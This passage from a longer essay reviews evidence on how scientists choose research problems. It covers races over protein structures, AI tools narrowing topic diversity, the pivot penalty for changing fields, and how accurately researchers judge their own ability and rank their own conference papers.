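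Protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to attract a race, in which teams worked on the same protein at the same time. This was an increase of only 4 percentage points, so perhaps one in ten very promising proteins attracted a race. Teams also finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster than the low-potential ones, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

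Hill and Stein explain this with a model in which the value of a project is its potential multiplied by the quality of the work. Each additional month improves the quality but gives a rival more time to publish first. Since high-potential projects attract more people, scientists have the most reason to rush them.

Another explanation is that promising proteins are harder to solve. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall with potential just as steeply in these groups, but it fell less steeply. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, and those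 led to expect more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together, these results make a good case that competition causes the rushing.

Racing also reduces how much each additional team contributes. If two teams solve the same protein, the second mostly provides a check on the first, but it still gets much of the credit. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. A scientist can therefore benefit from entering a race even when the field would have had the result without her.

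Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment to do it. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, at $120,000 per structure.

### AI tools and the range of topics

Scientists may also choose the same problems because their tools work on them. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders 1.37 years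 earlier.

The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect. A well-funded laboratory with good students is more likely to take up new methods and would publish a lot anyway.

To measure the range of topics, they used another model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers covered a smaller region in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper engaged with each other 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

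The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" goes too far. The study compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are only 0.75% of the total, so they can't by themselves have narrowed science by nearly 5%. But more scientists are adopting AI, and science as a whole could narrow if AI papers remain more concentrated.

Hao and colleagues looked for the reason and found that how much scientists used AI on a topic was almost unrelated to its popularity, existing impact or favour with funders, but the amount of available data mattered a lot. If data are the constraint, an AI system that supplies data should have the opposite effect. This seems to have happened with AlphaFold2, which gave researchers predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins in July 2021. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein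 (2026) found that basic research on proteins without a known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have seen no such shift in early drug development so far.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) adds that papers using AI tend to be more novel, though this depends on how researchers use it. This needn't contradict Hao and colleagues, since many papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still concentrate on the same few areas. Most of the period Hao and colleagues studied came before large language models, so their results are weak evidence about AI systems that help choose the problem or do much of the research.

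### Why scientists choose what they choose

Scientists who change topics mostly move to nearby ones, as they would if they chose by fit. But habit, expensive equipment and reviewers who want to see a track record would also keep them near their current topics, even if they would be just as productive elsewhere. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how much scientists' work suffers when they do move, an effect some researchers call the pivot penalty.

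Importance clearly has some influence on which problems scientists choose. In *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, He and Zhang (2009) studied three decades of discoveries about baker's yeast and found that biologists tended to reach important subjects earlier, although they preferred familiar subjects to new ones. The races over promising proteins also suggest that importance matters. However, Hill and Stein measured potential by predicted citations, and Rzhetsky and colleagues measured importance by the number of links, so these scientists were responding to what their colleagues found interesting. That is quite different from expected impact, particularly for problems whose main beneficiaries don't write papers.

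Funding has a weak effect on which problems established scientists choose, at least in the amounts that NIH calls offer. It probably matters more for students, who have less expertise to give up and often need a place in a group that can pay them.

The evidence on careers is harder to interpret. Hill and Stein's comparison with structural genomics groups comes closest to answering Fanelli, because both sets of researchers did the same kind of work under different incentives. It shows that competition for credit makes people less careful. It is much weaker evidence about how they choose problems, because the structural genomics groups had a mission to cover a variety of proteins and never chose freely.

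Chance may play a large part in which problems scientists choose. Jia and colleagues modeled a scientist as someone who walks at random along a seashore, where the topics change gradually, and picks up each shell she finds. Each shell stands for a paper. The model leaves out fit and importance, yet it produces roughly the same distribution of J as the real careers. This doesn't prove that physicists choose at random, because thousands of people with good but different reasons could produce the same pattern. But a scientist who changes topics in small steps is likely to stay near her first one, so whatever decided it, perhaps which supervisor had a vacancy that year, may still be shaping her work decades later.

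## How much does output depend on the match between researcher and problem?

Scientists who stay near their first topics rarely find out how well they would have done elsewhere. If they would have done about as well on most other problems, starting on a topic by chance does little harm, because they can move to a more important one and lose little output. If their output would halve, they give up a lot by moving. The evidence is indirect, because most studies of scientific careers compare different people, and only a few follow the same person from one subject to another.

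### How much scientists differ

In a study of expert performance cited by 80,000 Hours, the most prolific contributor to a field usually produced about 100 times as much as the least prolific. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to separate luck from stable differences between scientists. They followed 2,887 physicists whose publications spanned at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years.

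A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. That looks like a lottery in which people who write more papers simply hold more tickets. But a pure lottery fitted the data badly, because some physicists' papers consistently did better than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each physicist a constant, Q, and wrote

citations of a paper = Q × p

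where p stands for luck and comes from the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, Q had a variance of 0.21 and p had a variance of 0.93, so the stable factor accounts for 18% of the variation between papers (0.21 ÷ 1.14). One standard deviation of Q multiplies a paper's citations by 1.6, while one standard deviation of luck multiplies them by 2.6.

Luck averages out over many papers, so Q matters more for careers than for single papers. Over eight papers, the variance of average luck falls to about 0.12 and Q's share of the total variance rises to 64%. If Q is stable, a scientist's average in one period should correlate with their average in the next at about 0.64. *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)* (2016) reports a correlation of 0.61 for biomedical investigators over successive four-year periods, in which they typically published about eight papers. Even so, 47% of those who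 started in the top fifth had dropped out of it by the second period.

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same model to 1.2 million scientists and found that the person mattered more. Luck's share of the variation ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in astronomy, which leaves almost half for Q. Selection probably explains part of the gap, since physicists who have lasted 20 years are more alike than scientists in general. Short careers may also inflate Q's share, because an average over a few papers still contains a lot of luck.

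Q may reflect things other than talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each. The simulated scientists copied references from recent papers, and were more likely to copy one if its author already had many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most cited papers, which would happen about 0.2% of the time in a pure lottery. Early luck can therefore grow into a lasting advantage. But luck is unlikely to explain all differences in impact, because Simkin also found that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest awards in mathematics, were among the top 0.93% of mathematicians by citations. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra said that Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and may reflect institutions, location and gender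 as well as the research.

Q is mostly general ability in the broad sense, since a scientist keeps her quick mind, famous employer and well-known name from project to project. These advantages cancel out when she compares two problems. If one project suited her especially well, the result would count as luck in the model.

The stability of Q is some evidence that match matters less than ability. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers each, and in 95.1% of them Q changed no more than chance could explain, even though physicists move between topics. But with 25 papers in each half, luck alone can shift the estimate by a factor of up to about 1.7, so the test would usually miss a physicist whose papers became one and a half times as influential after a change of topic. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017)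 also notes that the Q-model is mainly designed to capture differences across people, not changes within a career.

### The pivot penalty

To study the effect of changing topics, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how far scientists move by comparing the journals they cite. It compares how often a new paper cites each journal with how often the author's papers from the previous three years did, using the same formula as J, the measure of change in physicists' interests. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if it cites none of them. A researcher who had modelled crime and then published on forecasting the spread of COVID-19 scored 0.95. One who had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza and then published on a COVID-19 vaccine scored 0.51, and a virologist who had already studied a related coronavirus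 in camels scored 0.18.

Hill and colleagues calculated pivot sizes for 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, averaging over the members of each team. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% became hits (the top 5% by citations), compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Larger pivots were associated with lower hit rates in 93.5% of fields, and the ten exceptions contained 0.18% of papers. Three of those exceptions were small areas of computer science, where the measure works poorly because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal.

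The same pattern appears in patents, which became less influential the further inventors moved from their earlier ones. The stock market also reacted less favourably to high-pivot patents. Counting unpublished papers would probably strengthen the pattern. Among 1.07 million preprints (papers posted before formal publication), nearly all of those with the smallest pivots later appeared in a journal or similar outlet, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the same proportion held for the main sample, the hit rate for the largest pivots would fall from 2.2% to about 1.5%.

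Papers in the lowest tenth of pivot size were three to seven times as likely as those in the highest tenth to pass citation thresholds ranging from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, and the disadvantage of large pivots was greater at the top 1% and 0.1% than at the lower thresholds. This counts against defending pivots as gambles that usually fail but occasionally pay off hugely, because large pivots should then do relatively better among the most cited papers.

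Much of the raw penalty for pivoting comes from differences between the people who pivot and those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the smallest pivots had a hit rate about 2.1 percentage points above the 5% base rate, and the largest had one about 1.8 points below it. In a sample of 3.7 million observations from 2005 to 2010, going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 lowered the hit rate by 7.5 points across everyone, but by only 4.1 points within one person. So about 45% of the drop came from differences between people, which are irrelevant to someone deciding between two problems.

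The within-person slope also suggests that an ordinary change of field reduces the chance of a hit by less than Hill and colleagues estimate. They report that papers in a field new to the author have an average pivot size of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for other papers, and that this difference goes with about a 40% drop in the chance of a hit. But they calculated the 40% from the relationship across all papers in recent years. With the within-person slope, an increase of 0.2 in pivot size corresponds to a drop of about 0.8 percentage points (0.2 × 4.1), or 16% of a 5% hit rate. This figure is rough, because the slope comes from a slightly earlier period and the relationship may not be linear, but it is probably the better guide for an individual.

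### Does moving cause the decline?

Reviewers and readers may distrust outsiders. If an unfamiliar author has to settle for a lesser journal, her paper will get fewer citations even if it is as good as her earlier work. Hill and colleagues checked this by comparing papers by the same person in the same journal. The slope became 26% flatter, so access to journals can explain at most a modest part of the penalty. It may explain even less, because weaker papers also end up in weaker journals, and comparing papers within a journal hides some of the decline in quality. A lack of reputation could still reduce citations after publication.

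A more serious worry is that people change topics when their work is already going badly. Zeng and colleagues suggest that young physicists may switch often because an area bores them or is too difficult for them to be productive in. Comparing a researcher with herself controls only for what stays constant about her, so it doesn't help if she moves because her grant has ended or her best idea has failed. Ruling out that problem requires studying moves made for reasons unrelated to how well the researcher was doing.

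When a journal retracts a paper, researchers who were building on it have a reason to change direction, even though the error wasn't theirs. Hill and colleagues compared 164,988 researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction, but had not written it, with 162,793 who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After a retraction, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

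The fall in hits is what one would expect if pivoting does harm, but its size is suspicious. If retractions affected later work only through pivoting, dividing the fall in hits by the increase in pivot size would give the effect of a full pivot. The result is a loss of about 16 percentage points, four times the 4.1 points from comparing each person's own papers. So either retractions also do damage in other ways, or people forced out of a topic suffer far more than people who choose to leave. Both seem plausible. For example, a researcher who was relying on a false result would lose her half-finished projects even if she stayed with her topic.

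Guilt by association is another possible route. *The Retraction Penalty* (2013) found that when researchers had not themselves reported the problem that led to a retraction, citations to their earlier work also fell, by 7.2% for papers published six to ten years before the retraction. Hill and colleagues excluded researchers with retracted papers, so any such effect in their sample was probably weaker.

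A smaller test in psychology has the same problem in an extreme form. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat 100 published experiments, and 64 of the attempts failed. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of the experiments that failed to replicate then pivoted slightly more, by 0.014, while their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. Dividing the fall in hit rate by the increase in pivoting implies that a full pivot lowers the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The standard error is about 60 points, so noise could be responsible, but the estimate can't be taken as the effect of pivoting. Both tests do support the claim that losing a line of research hurts, probably in part because researchers have to work on something less familiar.

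The COVID-19 pandemic drew many scientists away from their usual topics. Papers from 2020 had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. COVID-19 papers earned a premium on this measure, but scientists usually had to pivot further to write them, and for large pivots the penalty for moving away from earlier work cancelled most of the premium. In terms of the formula for combining impact and fit, the problem had become more valuable, at least to journals, but many of the people who took it up were a worse fit for it. Larger pivots were associated with worse results in both large and small teams, even though COVID-19 papers had 28% more authors than was usual for their fields, often including new collaborators.

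The penalty was less consistent across fields for COVID-19 papers than for other papers. In 2020 the slope was negative in 89.5% of fields for other papers but in only 59.5% for COVID-19 papers. Many fields had few COVID-19 papers, so the sign of the slope is noisy. It may also have mattered that nobody had much of a head start on a new virus, or that editors were less demanding while the topic was urgent.

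The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published an evaluation of the study's working-paper version. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the single evaluator praised the study's data and broad applicability but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting further. The evaluator also saw possible problems in the timing of rewards, changing journal preferences and the use of journals instead of fields.

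Hill and colleagues' supplementary tests deal with some of this. The penalty was similar whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition is unlikely to explain it, unless recognition takes more than a decade. The penalty also remained when they classified references by 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals, although on that coarser scale only 5% of papers had a pivot above 0.5. Changing journal preferences are harder to rule out, particularly as the reason the penalty has grown over time in most fields.

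The best of the four objections is that a hit rate leaves out what a researcher learns from a failed move and what her new colleagues learn from her. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that *Nature* responded to the study with an editorial arguing that science should encourage people to explore new fields. Such encouragement would help if institutions undervalue good work by newcomers. If newcomers' work is worse because they lack expertise, rewarding moves would mainly produce more of this weaker work, unless the benefits to others are large.

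### First papers and lasting moves

Pivot size compares a paper with the scientist's previous three years of work, whereas personal fit concerns the long run. A scientist who changes field permanently makes a large pivot at first, but her later papers count as small pivots because they cite the same journals as her recent work. The penalty therefore mostly reflects how newcomers perform. If they catch up after a few papers, it overstates how much fit matters over a decade of work.

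Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, looked at longer spans by comparing the first and last eight papers of 14,726 physicists. They found that physicists who had changed direction more were more likely to have increased their citations per paper. The result held after they adjusted for how much different areas of physics cite, so moving to a fashionable area doesn't explain it. After allowing for the number of papers in a career, they also found that physicists who changed direction published no more slowly than those who stayed.

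This is weak encouragement for people thinking of moving, because the sample contains only physicists who published at least 16 papers in one family of journals. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out people who tried a new area, failed and left science. The survivors may have been getting better anyway and used their success to try something new. Large changes also tended to build up gradually, since physicists who had moved a long way over their careers had usually moved further between adjacent groups of papers too. A series of small pivots may reduce output very little, even if jumping the same distance at once would reduce it a lot.

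In biomedicine, by contrast, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) compared periods within the same researcher's career and found that papers received 25.7% more citations each when the researcher was one standard deviation more specialised. The advantage was smaller for experienced researchers and for prolific ones. Specialising probably helps, but success could also lead to specialisation, since a researcher with a popular result has good reason to follow it up.

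Doctoral students are useful here because they have little expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) covers all 171,347 PhD applications to a large US university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different field from the programme. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between the two fields by comparing the language of paper abstracts from each, and adjusted for grades, test scores and other characteristics.

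An average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 5.3%, from a base of 15%, about as much as a drop of 0.06 in an applicant's grade average on a four-point scale. Among the students who enrolled, those who had made an average pivot graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time. But they published about as many papers as other students, received about as many citations, and were no more or less likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort by citations.

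So changing fields at the start of a career seems to delay researchers more than it lowers the quality of their work. The comparison may make the move look less harmful than it is, because committees presumably admitted the students who showed the most promise in the new field, and the data don't capture every sign of that promise. Finding no difference in early papers also doesn't rule out a modest difference later. Still, if the penalty for established scientists came mainly from a lasting mismatch between person and subject, we would expect to see some of it in these students' research. Its absence suggests that much of the penalty comes from losing accumulated knowledge and contacts, which people can rebuild.

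### Does matching people's interests help?

Studies of pivots measure match only indirectly, through distance from past work, and a distant problem may suit someone very well. Research on vocational interests measures match more directly, but for occupations rather than research problems. In an older article that it stopped updating in 2023, 80,000 Hours states that career tests based on matching interests correlate with job performance very weakly or not at all. Its current guide instead cites the correlation of 0.24 from hiring studies.

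Part of the disagreement is about which measure to correlate with performance. *Are you interested?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 74 studies, found that single interest scales correlated 0.14 with job performance and 0.26 with performance in training. A single scale measures how much someone likes, say, practical work, but not whether their job involves any, so it doesn't measure match. *Vocational Interests and Performance* (Nye, Su and colleagues, 2012) collected about 568 correlations from 60 studies and found that congruence, the similarity between a person's interests and their environment, predicted performance better than interest scores alone.

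The two meta-analyses agreed that interests predict performance but differed on congruence. Nye and colleagues returned to congruence in *Interest congruence and performance* (2017). In the blog post *Vocational interests don't seem so uninteresting after all* (2023), Stehlík, a specialist in workforce data, traces the sceptical view to low estimates in an influential 1998 review. Stehlík gave up that view after reading the 2017 paper and a newer analysis of hiring methods. 80,000 Hours' older statement was therefore too pessimistic, though the link is still weak.

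Interest tests also use very broad categories. Most researchers would score high on liking investigation, whatever they investigate, so a test that distinguishes scientists from salespeople may be useless to a biologist choosing which of two proteins to study. On the other hand, the correlation covers only interests. Particular skills, such as a talent for proofs or for delicate experiments, could also affect how well a problem suits a researcher.

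### How large the effect could be

The table converts these findings into ratios of a person's output on the better-matched problem to their output on the worse-matched one. The first three rows use hit rates. The estimate for interests assumes that the logarithm of productivity has a standard deviation of 1 across people, as in the earlier illustrative table.

| Comparison | Ratio | Main weakness |
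|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest pivots, all researchers | 3.4 | Includes differences in general ability |
| Smallest and largest pivots, same researcher | 2.2 | Describes papers soon after a move |
| Usual work and an ordinary change of field, same researcher | 1.2 | Assumes a straight-line penalty |
| PhD students from the same field and from another field | About 1 | Universities selected the students |
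| Interest match one standard deviation higher | 1.3 | Compares occupations, not research problems |

When a researcher makes a lasting choice between two problems they could seriously take up, the evidence is consistent with anything from almost no difference in output to roughly a factor of two. A typical difference of 1.2 to 1.5 times seems most plausible. In the earlier model, that corresponds to the match between researcher and problem accounting for about 5% to 20% of the variation in productivity.

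Individual cases could fall well outside that range, because the pivot studies estimate the average effect of distance, and two equally distant problems may suit the same person very differently. Scientists also choose their moves and presumably avoid problems they would be very bad at, so the moves in the data probably went better than random ones would have.

For the statistician choosing between antibiotic resistance and crop forecasts, a twofold difference in fit would be near the top of the range, and her head start with the crop data isn't enough to justify an estimate that high.

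## How accurately do researchers judge their own ability?

The difference in fit between two problems is usually modest, and the statistician has to estimate it mainly from her beliefs about herself. Psychologists have tested such beliefs for decades, typically by asking people how good they are at something and comparing their answers with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations.

### What self-ratings are worth

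Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of the correlation between people's ratings of their own ability and their actual performance. The correlation averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.63, with only one meta-analysis above 0.39.

A correlation of 0.29 means that self-ratings predict performance only slightly better than guessing. If both measures follow bell curves and we pick two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating is also the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone whose self-rating is higher than 84% of people's should expect to outperform only about 61% of them. Some of the mismatch arises because supervisors' evaluations are an imperfect measure of performance. But in the ten meta-analyses that reported results with and without a correction for measurement error,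 the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.27 to 0.35.

Self-ratings were more accurate for some tasks than for others:

| Comparison | Higher correlation | Lower correlation | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a specific skill or a broad one | 0.28 (specific) | 0.18 (broad) | 7 |
| Objective or subjective measure of performance | 0.30 (objective) | 0.22 (subjective) | 4 of each |
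| Familiar or unfamiliar task | 0.32 (familiar) | 0.26 (unfamiliar) | 2 |
| Simple or highly complex task | 0.32 (simple) | 0.20 (complex) | 2 |
| Rating after or before the task | 0.29 (after) | 0.27 (before) | 4 |

People judged their language skills most accurately (0.63) and their nonverbal skills, such as reading expressions, least accurately (0.09). Zell and Krizan think feedback explains the difference. Language learners constantly find out whether they have understood, while few people ever learn whether someone they took for a liar was lying. The explanation is plausible, but each figure comes from a single meta-analysis, and nobody tested it by varying the amount of feedback. Zell and Krizan also didn't test whether the differences in the table could be due to chance.

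If the differences are real, they suggest that someone choosing a research problem will find it hard to judge their own ability. Research is complex, other people judge its quality, and feedback can take years. "I would be good at antibiotic resistance" is also a broad claim about an unfamiliar task. More encouragingly, the last row of the table shows that people who rated themselves before a task were almost as accurate as those who did so afterwards. But most people predicting an exam result have already sat many exams, so this finding may not apply to the statistician, who has never worked on resistance.

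A correlation also can't show whether everyone's self-ratings are too high. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a 2004 review by Dunning, Heath and Suls, reports that they usually are. On average, people rate themselves above average and expect to finish projects sooner than they do.

The best-known claim about overrating is the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on a test overrated themselves the most, and argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice. Much of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. In a hypothetical group, everybody's self-ratings are equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.29 with performance, and everybody inflates their rating by 20 percentile points. The bottom quarter of performers, who average about the 12th percentile, would place themselves near the 60th. The top quarter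 would place themselves near the 80th, slightly too low. The pattern appears because noisy ratings regress toward the mean. Unskilled people may still know themselves less well, but comparing average ratings with average scores can't establish that.

### How researchers rate their own papers

Researchers might judge their own ability better than most people do, since reviewers regularly tell them what is wrong with their work. Machine learning is a convenient field for checking this, because its main conferences review full papers and many authors submit several at once.

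Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in 2021. They asked how likely each paper was to be accepted, and mentioned that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers in the previous four years. The median answer was 70%. NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of papers that year, so authors overestimated their chances almost threefold. Respondents weren't unusually successful, since 27% of the responses were about accepted papers.

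When authors gave their papers up to a 35% chance of acceptance, their forecasts were close to the actual acceptance rates. Forecasts above 35% had no correlation with the outcome, so papers given a 90% chance were accepted no more often, on average, than papers given 50%.

More experienced authors were slightly better at predicting whether their papers would be accepted. Rastogi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. The more senior authors, whom NeurIPS had invited to oversee other reviewers, scored 0.33, and those it had invited as ordinary reviewers scored 0.36. Both groups would have done better by giving every paper a 50% chance (0.25) or the usual acceptance rate (about 0.19).

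Only about a quarter of the possible responses came in, and some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, although the organisers promised confidentiality. Authors may also have judged their papers correctly but overlooked how unpredictable the conference's decisions were. NeurIPS sent a tenth of that year's submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 23% of them, so even an excellent paper was far from certain to get in. But ignoring this randomness should have made authors too pessimistic about their weak papers as well as too optimistic about their strong ones, and fewer than 15% of the forecasts put the chance of acceptance below 40%. Most of the error therefore looks like ordinary overconfidence.

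Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank their papers by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed almost as often, 32% of the time, so the reviewers were not necessarily at fault.

The disagreement between co-authors gives a rough idea of how accurate each of them can be. Suppose each picks the better paper with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

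p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. The true figure is probably lower, because co-authors share some mistakes. For example, both might overrate the paper that took them longest. On the other hand, some of them may disagree about what counts as a contribution, with one valuing a theorem and the other the software. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that papers may have no objective order at all.

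### Do authors know which of their papers is best?

Authors' rankings of their own papers look more useful when the outcome is citations. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed authors at ICML, another large machine learning conference, immediately after the 2023 submission deadline. They collected rankings from 1,342 authors covering 2,592 papers. They told the authors that the rankings would not affect any decisions, so the authors had little reason to lie.

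Su, Collina and colleagues (*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, 2025) then counted the citations that 1,527 of the papers received over 16 months. Papers that their authors had ranked first received 19.99 citations on average, twice as many as those ranked last. The table combines both studies' results.

| Outcome | Author's top-ranked paper | Author's bottom-ranked paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mean review score before authors replied (1 to 10) | 4.80 | 4.50 |
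| Share accepted | 37.8% | 26.1% |
| Mean citations if accepted | 27.36 | 13.82 |
| Median citations if accepted | 8 | 6 |
| Mean citations if rejected | 12.41 | 6.36 |
| Median citations if rejected | 3 | 2 |

The medians are much closer together than the means, so an author's favourite paper typically did only slightly better than her least favourite. Most of the difference between the means came from a few highly cited papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the top choice of at least one of their authors. Since short rankings were the most common, chance alone would have put perhaps half of the 22 first. Rare successes account for much of the value of research, so an ability to spot them would be useful, but 22 papers is a small sample for judging whether authors have it.

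Authors also seemed to know the limits of their rankings. Su, Zhang and colleagues asked them how likely reviewers were to score their bottom-ranked paper at least as high as their top-ranked one. The average answer was 36.6%, and reviewers did so for 42.2% of authors. These authors were slightly overconfident, but far less so than the authors at NeurIPS.

Su, Collina and colleagues concluded that authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations better than review scores do. The evidence is fairly good for papers that ICML rejected. Among each author's rejected papers, those with the highest review scores after the authors had replied to reviewers averaged 9.99 citations, and those with the lowest averaged 9.15. The gap was much larger when the papers were divided by the authors' own rankings.

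For accepted papers, the conclusion depends heavily on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. Removing that paper once from each comparison leaves averages of roughly 24 citations for authors' top choices and 14 for their bottom choices, and roughly 26 and 14 for reviewers', so reviewers would have done about as well as authors. Reviewers also gave their highest score among an author's papers to 14 of the 22 most cited, compared with 17 that authors ranked first.

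### Could authors have made their favourites succeed?

An author who believes in a paper may post it earlier, cite it herself and talk about it more, all of which could raise its citations even if it were no better than her other work. Su, Collina and colleagues checked the first two. Authors posted their top-ranked papers online only four days earlier on average, and the results held without self-citations.

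Promotion is harder to rule out. Top-ranked papers already had more than twice as many citations as bottom-ranked ones in the first two months after the conference opened. Su and colleagues argue that publicity at the conference can't explain this, because it takes months to write a new paper citing work heard about there. That is a reasonable argument about publicity at the conference, but authors had posted more than half of the papers before they saw their reviews, so they could have started promoting them months earlier. Top-ranked papers also received about twice as many stars on the software site GitHub (755 against 347 for accepted papers), but promotion would raise stars too. An author may also put more work into a top-ranked paper after ranking it, by improving the code or writing a follow-up paper.

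Authors may also have based their rankings partly on other people's feedback, which is sensible but means the rankings don't reflect only their own insight. Bottom-ranked papers were more likely to have failed at an earlier conference, so their authors had often already seen bad reviews. More than a quarter of the papers were online before the submission deadline, so their authors could have noticed which ones attracted attention.

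Authors probably know something about their papers that reviewers miss, though a twofold difference in citations likely overstates how much. The published citation results also cover only one conference, and the researchers had an interest in the outcome, because one of them, Weijie Su, had already invented a way to use such rankings in peer review.

### What happens when the rankings count

Su's Isotonic Mechanism changes review scores as little as possible while making them follow the author's own ranking of her papers. Suppose reviewers give an author's four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3, but she ranks the third above the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, so the scores become 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

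In the 2023 data, Su, Zhang and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted the score in this way, and compared it with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the squared error by up to 23%. Part of the gain comes from averaging itself rather than from what authors know. Averaging two very noisy scores tends to reduce the error whatever the reason for averaging them, so even random rankings would probably have helped somewhat.

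The paper appeared in a statistics journal with comments from other researchers. In one of them, *From Authors to Reviewers*, Wang and Shi (2025) pointed out that the proof that honesty is an author's best strategy assumes a single conference. Since conferences recur every year, authors could try different rankings and learn which ones benefit them. Wang and Shi also thought the method was unfair to people with only one submission, who cannot rank anything, and proposed using each reviewer's ranking of the papers instead. In their simulation, reviewers' rankings reduced the error more than authors' rankings did whenever reviewers were biased, even though the simulated authors knew the true order.

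Other commentators suggested more specific ways rankings could go wrong. A professor might favour the paper of a student who needs a job, or an author might rank a safe paper low to help a borderline one get accepted. In their reply, *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that real incentives can be more complex than those in the theory. On fairness, they answer that 77% of the papers at ICML 2023 had at least one author with several submissions, so the method could cover most papers even though it leaves out most authors. In the original survey, 59.4% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted.

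ICML adopted a cautious version of the method in 2026. According to Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, authors with several papers can choose to rank them, and the conference calculates how much the method would change each score. The area chairs who oversee the reviews learn whether the change would be large, but not whether the author thinks the score is too high or too low. They can then look at the reviews again or recruit another reviewer. A ranking doesn't directly change a paper's score, so authors have less reason to lie.

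Su, Zhang and colleagues are also running a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, which should show how well the method works in practice. But because nothing depended on the 2023 rankings, they may remain the better evidence of what authors really believe about their work.

### From finished papers to untried problems

Authors overrate their work but rank it somewhat better than chance. One likely reason is that an author's general confidence inflates her opinion of everything she writes, so it cancels when she compares two of her own papers, just as general ability cancels when she compares two problems. If the statistician likewise believes she is 50% more productive than she really is on both crops and resistance, the ratio between her two estimates is still correct, and the break-even comparison depends only on that ratio. Overrating herself would still mislead her if one problem required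 a minimum level of skill, or if she took a job from someone who would have done it better.

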